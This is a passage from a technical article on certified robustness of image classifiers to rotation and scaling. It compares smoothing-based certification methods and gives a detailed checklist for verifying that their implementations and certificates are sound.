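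Part of this gain probably comes from the training images rather than from smoothing, because the TSS networks trained on rotated or rescaled images and the undefended ones trained only on ordinary images. For anyone who wants robustness without a proof, the useful comparison is between TSS and a network trained on rotated images without pixel noise, but the published tables do not include such a network.

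### Certification time

The times below are averages per image. DistSPT spends time first on bounding E and then on smoothing.

| Attack | TSS | DistSPT, bounding E | DistSPT, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±50°, MNIST | 20 s | 53 s | 21 s |
| Rotation ±10°, CIFAR-10 | 53 s | 51 s | 93 s |
| Rotation ±30°, CIFAR-10 | 141 s | 82 s | 92 s |
| Rotation ±30°, ImageNet | 2,358 s | 74 s | 397 s |
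| Scaling ±30%, MNIST | 18 s | – | – |
| Scaling ±30%, CIFAR-10 | 42 s | – | – |
| Scaling ±30%, ImageNet | 1,201 s | – | – |

The TSS times seem to leave out the computation of √M. For rotation with brightness on CIFAR-10, the main list gives 62.3 seconds. This matches the certification time in another table, which lists 22.5 seconds separately for the error bound, so the total would be about 85 seconds.

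The 74-second time for DistSPT on ImageNet comes from a server running 128 threads. The same step, which only samples attack angles, takes 766 seconds on the desktop machine that Fischer and colleagues used for everything else. Li and colleagues used one Tesla T4 graphics card and a 24-core server processor, while Fischer and colleagues used two RTX 2080 Ti cards. Differences in running time of less than a factor of two or three should therefore not decide the choice of method.

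TSS took an average of 2,358 seconds to process each of the 500 ImageNet photographs for rotation, the equivalent of nearly two weeks on one machine. Scaling took about one week. The rotation average includes photographs that TSS rejected early, so those it certifies probably take longer.

Adding perturbations to the attack also increases the time required. For rotations up to 30° with brightness changes on CIFAR-10, allowing an extra ℓ2 perturbation of 0.05 raised the time from 157 to 520 seconds and lowered certified accuracy from 61.4% to 55.2%.

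Certification time matters less to someone who only wants to use the classifier. The TSS classifier labels a new image from noisy copies of it, without rotating it, because the sampled angles are used only for certification. DistSPT has to rotate each new image many times and add noise to every rotated copy, even when no certificate is needed.

### Choosing the range

A wider range covers more attacks but leaves fewer images with a certificate. Li and colleagues took the networks they had trained for the ranges above and certified them for wider ones. The ImageNet rows include brightness changes of up to 20% for rotation and 30% for scaling.

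| Task | Original range | Wider | Widest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, MNIST | 97.4% at ±50° | 97.4% at ±55° | 96.6% at ±60° |
| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | 63.6% at ±30° | 57.6% at ±40° | 37.4% at ±60° |
| Rotation, ImageNet | 26.8% at ±30° | 26.2% at ±35° | 21.8% at ±45° |
| Scaling, MNIST | 97.2% at ±30% | 96.8% at ±40% | 96.0% at ±50% |
| Scaling, CIFAR-10 | 58.8% at ±30% | 51.0% at ±40% | 43.4% at ±50% |
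| Scaling, ImageNet | 23.4% at ±30% | 18.4% at ±40% | 11.6% at ±50% |

For photographs, widening the rotation range by half removes few certificates, but widening the scaling range from 30% to 50% removes half of the scaling certificates. The lower end of the scaling range probably causes this loss, since a photograph shrunk to half its size loses three quarters of its pixels. Li and colleagues allowed shrinking and enlargement by the same percentage, so an asymmetric range, such as 0.8 to 1.5, might keep more certificates.

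### Other ways of dealing with interpolation

DeepG's linear bounds on each pixel's value already include the effects of bilinear interpolation, and with a single rotation there is no composition error. Fischer and colleagues describe Semantify-NN's handling of rotation as similar to an earlier method of this kind.

The hard part is passing the limits through the network, because they get looser at every layer. According to both groups, DeepG can't handle networks of the size used on ImageNet, and it verified no CIFAR-10 images against scaling by up to 30%. Where it works, its proofs are stronger than a smoothing certificate, and the network it verifies needs only one evaluation to label an image. Work on deterministic verification has continued, for example in the 2026 paper on homographies mentioned earlier.

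For whole-pixel shifts, listing every possible image avoids the problem. Li and colleagues tested this on their own networks and certified 98.8% of MNIST images for shifts of up to 8 pixels, 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images for up to 20 pixels, and 43.2% of ImageNet images for up to 100 pixels. Smoothing over shifts certified 99.6%, 80.8% and 50.0%, but those certificates, unlike the ones from listing, assume that shifts with reflection padding add up exactly, which fails at the border.

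In GSmooth, the network that Hao and colleagues train to imitate the transformation has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

where θ is the parameter, x is the image, and F₁, F₂ and H are three smaller networks. F₁ and F₂ turn the parameter and the image into lists of numbers of the same length. The program adds the two lists, and H turns the sum into the transformed image.

If the attacker applies the transformation with parameter ξ, producing y_ξ, and the defender then applies it with θ, the sum in the middle is F₁(θ) + F₂(y_ξ). For a transformation that composes perfectly, a small change in ξ would have the same effect on this sum as an equal change in θ. In general the effects differ, and Hao and colleagues cover the difference by adding a second kind of random noise directly to the sum. Let D be the largest size of this difference, per unit of the parameter, over the range. If the noise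 is normal, with standard deviation σ₁ for the parameter and σ₂ for the sum, and F₁ is linear, their argument gives the radius

R = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²)

When D = 0, this is the usual radius for composable transformations. For σ₁ = 10°, σ₂ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 23° if D = 0 and about 10° if D is 0.05 per degree. Like E in DistSPT, D measures how badly the transformation fails to compose.

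Two numbers matter when judging such a certificate. The first is D, which Hao and colleagues find by optimising over the attacker's parameter. If the optimiser settles on a local maximum below the global one, D is too small and the radius too large, so a strict proof needs an upper bound on D over the parameter's whole range. The second is the gap between the imitation and the real transformation. For rotation, the imitation would have to reproduce the interpolated pixels, so interpolation errors become part of this gap.

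Summarizing earlier work, Hao and colleagues give rotation as an example of transformations that are "easy to analyze due to their resolvable mathematical properties". Rotation is not resolvable on a pixel grid, and a reader who took this description literally would leave out the interpolation error bound.

A proof leaves out interpolation error whenever it adds the attacker's angle to the random one before any pixel values are computed. This is easy to overlook when a method adds noise to the coordinates at which the program samples the image, because coordinates do add exactly. Such a proof covers a program that has the original image and both sets of coordinates, but a real attacker supplies an image that has already been interpolated, and the defender has to interpolate it again.

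Rotated digits also appear in research where the certificate has nothing to do with rotation. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, smooth a network that looks at a digit and predicts its angle. The attacker adds a pixel perturbation of limited ℓ2 length, and the certificate states that the predicted angle moves by no more than a tolerance ε. In the simplest version, the radius is

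R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C))

where C is the variance of the network's predictions on noisy copies. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 5°, the tolerance is 10° and σ is 0.25, the radius is about 0.32. Zhang and Frank obtain larger radii by also measuring how steeply the smoothed prediction changes.

The attacker does not rotate the image, so this calculation omits the interpolation bound. A certificate against rotation would be pointless for this task, since the prediction should change when the digit rotates. Results on "MNIST rotation" from this line of work are therefore not comparable with those of TSS or DistSPT.

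### Which method to use

The choice of method depends first on whether the certificate must cover input images that may already have been rotated. If it must, TSS and DeepG are unsuitable despite their higher accuracy, because they require the original image. After that, image size matters most.

| Images and requirement | Method | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, no proof required | BaseSPT | 76% on ImageNet under a ±30° attack, about 5 s per image |
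| Digits or 32 × 32 images, score for a test set | TSS | 59% to 97%, usually within three minutes per image |
| Small images and networks, no failure rate acceptable | DeepG | 62.5% on CIFAR-10 at ±10°, little at ±30° |
| Small images received with unknown rotation, from a known source | DistSPT, E tested on a sample | at ±30°, 85% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10 |
| Digits received with unknown rotation, from any source | IndivSPT | 81% certified at ±10°, about 25 s per image |
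| Photographs, score for a test set | TSS with σ near 0.5 | 30% for rotation, 26% for scaling, 20 to 40 minutes per image |
| Photographs received with unknown rotation | DistSPT, against random angles only | 6% to 12% on ImageNet at ±30° |
| Whole-pixel shifts | listing every shift | 43% on ImageNet for shifts up to 100 pixels |

The accuracies in the table all come from networks of 2021 or earlier, and better networks should raise them. Li and colleagues say they did not fully explore training, so someone starting now could keep the method and replace the network.

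## Checking an implementation and its certificates

A certificate can be wrong even if the theorem behind it is right, because the program may not do what the theorem assumes. Both of the main research groups had this problem, and in each case someone outside the group found it.

### Two bugs and the figures that changed

Maurice Weber and Linyi Li, who co-wrote the TSS paper, pointed out a bug in the SPT code. Fischer and colleagues fixed it and replaced their results for DistSPT and IndivSPT. Li and colleagues thank Adel Bibi of the University of Oxford for finding a bug in their own initial implementation. Neither paper describes its bug.

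The table compares DistSPT's results for rotation in the NeurIPS version with the corrected ones.

| Data set | E, first | E, corrected | Certified accuracy, first | Certified accuracy, corrected | Median angle, first | Median angle, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.55 | 0.45 | 97% | 89% | 44.9° | 57.2° |
| CIFAR-10, 50 random angles | 0.77 | 0.55 | 54% | 31% | 18.4° | 30° |
| CIFAR-10, 200 random angles | 0.77 | 0.55 | 56% | 32% | 25.4° | 30° |
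| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 1.20 | 73% | 74% | 30° | 30° |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 1.35 | 73% | 64% | 30° | 30° |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 1.20 | 23% | 23% | 16.2° | 21.5° |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 1.35 | 23% | 16% | 16.2° | 21.5° |

Certified accuracy fell by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10, and from 95% to 64% for shifts of MNIST digits. The bug may not explain all of this, because the networks, the error bounds and the numbers of samples changed too. For instance, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 base network fell from 72% to 56%.

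The ImageNet figures seem unaffected if E stays at 1.20, but the guarantee behind them is weaker. Fischer and colleagues first reported that this bound held for at least 99% of photographs, and the corrected figure is 97%. Restoring the 99% guarantee requires raising E to 1.35, which lowers certified accuracy by 10 points on Restricted ImageNet and 7 on ImageNet.

Readers could have caught one problem without running any code. The introduction to the NeurIPS version gave 73% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet "for rotations with up to ±30°". But that figure included images with any positive certified angle, and a quarter of those angles were about 12° or less in the paper's table. The corrected introduction gives 50% for ±30°.

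### Is the error bound really a bound?

The most important check is whether the program maximised the error over every angle the attacker may choose, or only over a sample of them. Sampling is tempting because it is much faster. Fischer and colleagues mark their sampled ImageNet values with a # sign, but someone copying the numbers into a summary can easily leave it out.

Refining the grid usually shows whether a reported error is a proven upper bound or only the largest error among the sampled angles. A proven bound tends to fall as the grid gets finer, because the allowance for unchecked angles shrinks. In TSS, √M fell from 0.131 to 0.050 when the second-level grid became ten times as fine. The largest sampled error can only stay the same or rise as the program adds more angles. If the reported "bound" rises, the implementation has left out the Lipschitz term or the interval analysis.

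A sampled maximum can be misleading even with many samples. In a later test on ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues could show that setting E to 0.95 was valid for only 75% of photographs, although the largest composition error in the first round of sampling was 0.91. The later test is much stricter because a photograph fails if even one of 8,000 random angles gives an error above 0.95. With E at 0.95, certified accuracy is 30%, so in the worst case most of the certificates rest on an invalid bound.

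The program also needs fresh samples to test E after choosing it. For the single-image version of DistSPT, Fischer and colleagues set E to 1.1 times the largest error at 100 random angles, then used another 400 to estimate how often the error exceeds E. Reusing the first 100 would make E look better than it is, because E was set above all of their errors.

### Does the deployed rotation match the certified one?

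The certificate covers one rotation routine, and a deployed system may use another. Li and colleagues, for example, used their own C routine, while a deployed system would more likely call a standard image library. The difference can be checked directly by rotating the same images with both routines and measuring the ℓ2 distance between the results.

Some mismatches have a recognisable signature:

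- **Centre.** The centre of the grid is at (W − 1)/2, but programmers often write W/2. The mistake adds a shift of 0.37 pixels to a 30° rotation. A 90° rotation of a square image should rearrange the pixels exactly, and with the wrong centre the result is off by one whole pixel.
- **Kernel.** Rotate a single white pixel by 30°. Bilinear interpolation gives only greys between black and white, nearest-neighbour gives no greys at all, and bicubic produces values below 0 unless the program clips them.
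- **Padding.** Rotate a white image and look at the corners. Some routines also enlarge the canvas to fit the rotated picture, so that a later resize shrinks the content.
- **Resizing.** The program has to resize and rotate in the same order as in the certificate. A wrong order is hard to see by eye, so the reviewer has to read the calls.

If the two routines provably never differ by more than r, TSS can account for the difference by using the condition √M + r < R, which also covers an extra pixel perturbation of length r. For SPT, the simplest remedy is to estimate E again with the routine in use.

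Rounding to 8 bits needs a separate check because TSS defines rotation without a rounding step, but an attacker who saves the rotated image as an ordinary file will round it. Fischer and colleagues include rounding in E. Inside the disc mask of a CIFAR-10 image, rounding can add up to 0.092 to the distance, nearly twice the average √M of 0.050 in the best CIFAR-10 setting. At that setting's noise level of 0.05, covering both √M and the rounding error would require about 9,997 of 10,000 labels to agree at every sampled angle.

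The usual rounding error is around 0.053, smaller than the worst case. Li and colleagues tested an extra perturbation of 0.05, which lowered certified accuracy from 70.2% to 64.2% for rotations up to 10° with brightness changes. Rounding therefore probably lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several percentage points, and a strict worst-case allowance would lower it further.

### Are the mask, the blur and the noise in the right place?

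If prediction and certification use separate functions and a programmer changes only one, the mask or blur can end up missing from one of them. Accuracy may not reveal the error, since the earlier tests of base networks on MNIST showed almost no difference with or without either step.

A simple way to test the mask is to replace everything outside the disc with random values, then run the original and altered images with the same random seed. The network's outputs should be identical. To test the blur, one can compare a fine checkerboard with a plain grey image, since the two should be nearly the same by the time they reach the network.

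The program has to add the noise after the blur. To check this, the reviewer can record the network's input with and without noise and measure the standard deviation of the difference, which should equal the stated σ. If the program adds the noise first, the CIFAR-10 blur reduces its standard deviation to about 29% of σ, and a certificate that uses the blurred error with the full σ is invalid.

### Angles in radians, and jumps in scaling

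Mixing up degrees and radians is dangerous when it makes the Lipschitz term 57 times too small. The program then issues more certificates than it should, and the higher count can be mistaken for better performance.

A slope test can catch an L that is too small, such as one given per degree instead of per radian. The test divides the change in squared distance between neighbouring second-level angles by the step in radians, and no result may exceed L. In the 5 × 5 example with the white pixel beside the centre, the squared distance from the 0° image rises by about 0.51 per radian between 5° and 10°. The correct L of 11.7 passes easily, but the same L converted to a rate per degree is 0.20 and fails. Passing doesn't prove that L is right, because L is normally a large overestimate and a moderate mistake can go undetected. The reviewer should therefore also check that the constant and the interval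 length come from the same version of the formula.

For scaling, the program must handle the factors at which a ring of pixels turns black. Li and colleagues give pseudocode only for rotation, and their proof for scaling leaves the case with jumps to the reader, so the implementer probably had to work out this part of the code independently.

Treating a jump as if it were smooth is safe, but it makes the error bound needlessly large. On a white 224 × 224 colour image, the jump just below a factor of 1 has a length of about 52, and the ordinary formula would give a √M of at least 37. Skipping the intervals that contain jumps is unsafe. The reviewer can have the program list its jumps, then measure distances on both sides of a few of them. There should be 34 jumps for this image size and factors from 0.7 to 1.3, or none if the program applies a scaling mask.

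### How the program divides the failure rate

Each certificate depends on many statistical tests, and every test can go wrong by chance. TSS allows a total failure rate of 0.1% per image and DistSPT allows 1%.

| Method | Test | Permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| TSS | vote at each of N sampled parameters | 0.1%/N, or 0.00018% for N = 556 |
| DistSPT | pixel-noise certificate at each random angle | 0.5% divided by the number of angles, or 0.0025% for 200 |
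| DistSPT | count over the random angles | 0.4% |
| DistSPT | test of E | 0.1% |

The typical mistake is to give every inner test the whole failure allowance instead of dividing it among the tests. With 200 angles at 0.5% each, an image could have one wrong inner radius on average. Dividing the allowance lowers the largest possible inner radius only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.77 in the MNIST setting. The NeurIPS version of SPT instead gave each inner test a failure rate of 0.2% and deducted this from the outer vote share. Either approach can work, but a program that uses neither is wrong.

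TSS uses progressive sampling, which gives each angle up to 40 chances to pass by luck, one for each batch of 256 noisy copies, all at the same level of 0.1%/N. Its pseudocode doesn't address this.

The certificate is still sound, for a reason Li and colleagues don't give. An image can be falsely certified only if at least one angle's true majority is too small and that angle passes anyway. The chance of this is at most 40 × 0.00018%, or about 0.007%, which is well below 0.1%. The other angles don't add to this chance, because the image is certified only if every angle passes. The same reasoning works whenever there are at least as many sampled parameters as batches.

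Calling the confidence-bound function directly is also a useful check. Some functions take the failure rate and others take the confidence, so a programmer may pass 0.999 where the function requires 0.001. For 100 agreeing labels out of 100 and a failure rate of 0.001, the lower bound should be 0.933. Passing 0.999 by mistake gives 0.99999.

The allowed failure rate covers one attempt per image. If someone reruns rejected images with new random seeds, or tries several noise levels and keeps the best certificate for each image, the failure rate rises with each attempt.

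### Floating-point arithmetic

The smoothing theorem assumes real-number arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic. Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* that this difference can make a computed certificate false, even if the rest of the program is correct.

For example, suppose a noisy pixel comes out near 0.01 in single precision. If the original pixel was 0, the result is just the noise, and the representable numbers near 0.01 are about a billionth apart. If the original was 0.5, the noise must have been near −0.49, where representable numbers are 32 times as far apart, and the sum has that coarser spacing. A classifier could therefore often be able to distinguish the two originals by the last binary digits of the noisy pixel.

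The theorem relies on the noisy copies of two similar images overlapping, so that no classifier can separate them completely. With enough pixels, a classifier might separate them almost perfectly using the last digits of the pixel values. An ordinary network is unlikely to use these digits, but the theorem is meant to hold for every base classifier, including one built to obtain false certificates.

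The remedy is to restrict pixel values to a fixed grid, draw the noise from the same grid so that the sums are exact, and derive the guarantee for this discrete noise. Voráček and Hein found that the resulting sound certificates were very similar to the usual ones. Rotated images must first be rounded to the grid, because interpolation produces values between grid points. With a 16-bit grid, rounding adds at most 0.006 to the distance between two 224 × 224 colour images, which seems small.

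Rounding errors in the certificate's own arithmetic can also make a certified radius slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples just inside such radii. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction. The same precaution makes sense for √M and E, which are sums over many thousands of pixels.

### Attacking the certified range

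After these checks, the reviewer should attack the certified images and count the violations. The attack should use the deployed rotation routine on random angles across the range, with extra ones near the ends, and then adjust the worst angles in small steps. For scaling, the reviewer should also test factors close to the jumps.

Li and colleagues compare totals instead. In their experiments, certified accuracy never exceeds accuracy under attack, and they say this verifies that their certification is valid. I think they claim too much. For rotations on ImageNet, they certified 152 of 500 photographs, and 189 survived the attacks. The comparison has to be made image by image, because the totals would be the same if the attacks had broken 20 of the certified photographs and 57 uncertified ones had survived.

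A smoothed classifier's answer comes from random samples, so an apparent violation may be noise. The reviewer should repeat the vote at that angle with a large fresh sample before counting the violation. A few real violations may also be within the permitted failure rate. With a rate of 0.1% and 500 images, three or more false certificates would occur in about 1.4% of cases, so three confirmed violations are strong evidence of a fault.

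Finding no violations is much weaker evidence. Even if the attack finds none on 152 certified photographs, it could still succeed on up to 2% of such photographs, at 95% confidence. It may also have missed the harmful angles. To test whether the attack can detect violations, the reviewer can break the program on purpose, for instance by making it ignore the interpolation error. In the earlier test of BaseSPT, ignoring this error produced violations on 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images.

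Testing the error bound without the network also helps, because measuring distances between rotated images is fast and the reviewer can try far more angles. A single distance above √M means the bound is wrong. E may fail at a small share of random angles, so the reviewer has to compare the share that fail with ρ_E.

### When the camera turns instead of the picture

Even a correct certificate doesn't cover images rotated by tilting the camera, because the camera takes a new picture instead of resampling an existing one. The disc mask removes the differences between the new and resampled images in the corners, but pixels inside the disc differ too.

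Sensor noise alone can put a new photograph outside the certified radius. Noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range adds an ℓ2 distance of about 3.4 over the disc of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, while TSS can certify a radius of at most about 1.5 at its main ImageNet noise level. A new photograph also differs in focus, exposure and lighting, and if the camera moves as well as turning, near objects shift against the background.

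Scaling has the same problem. Moving a camera closer to an object reveals detail that enlarging the image can't create. When the camera moves away, each sensor pixel averages light from a larger area, whereas bilinear shrinking can skip some of the original pixels.

Li and colleagues tested a TSS classifier on images with simulated fog, snow, frost and similar corruptions, which they describe as modelling physical attacks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier scored 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an undefended network and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions. On ImageNet, it scored 21.9%, between the undefended network's 18.3% and AugMix's 25.7%. This is encouraging, but the classifier was built for blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, and the corruptions were again computed from existing images. The results provide little evidence about camera rotation and come with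 no guarantee.

In their 2025 critique, Cullen and colleagues warn that users may take "guaranteed" robustness to mean security, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. For rotation, a more precise description of the certificate would prevent some of this confusion. Users may think "robust to rotations up to 30°" covers a tilted camera. The wording "same label after one bilinear rotation of this 224 × 224 image about its centre, by up to 30°, with a failure rate of 0.1%" is clumsy, but it states what the certificate covers.
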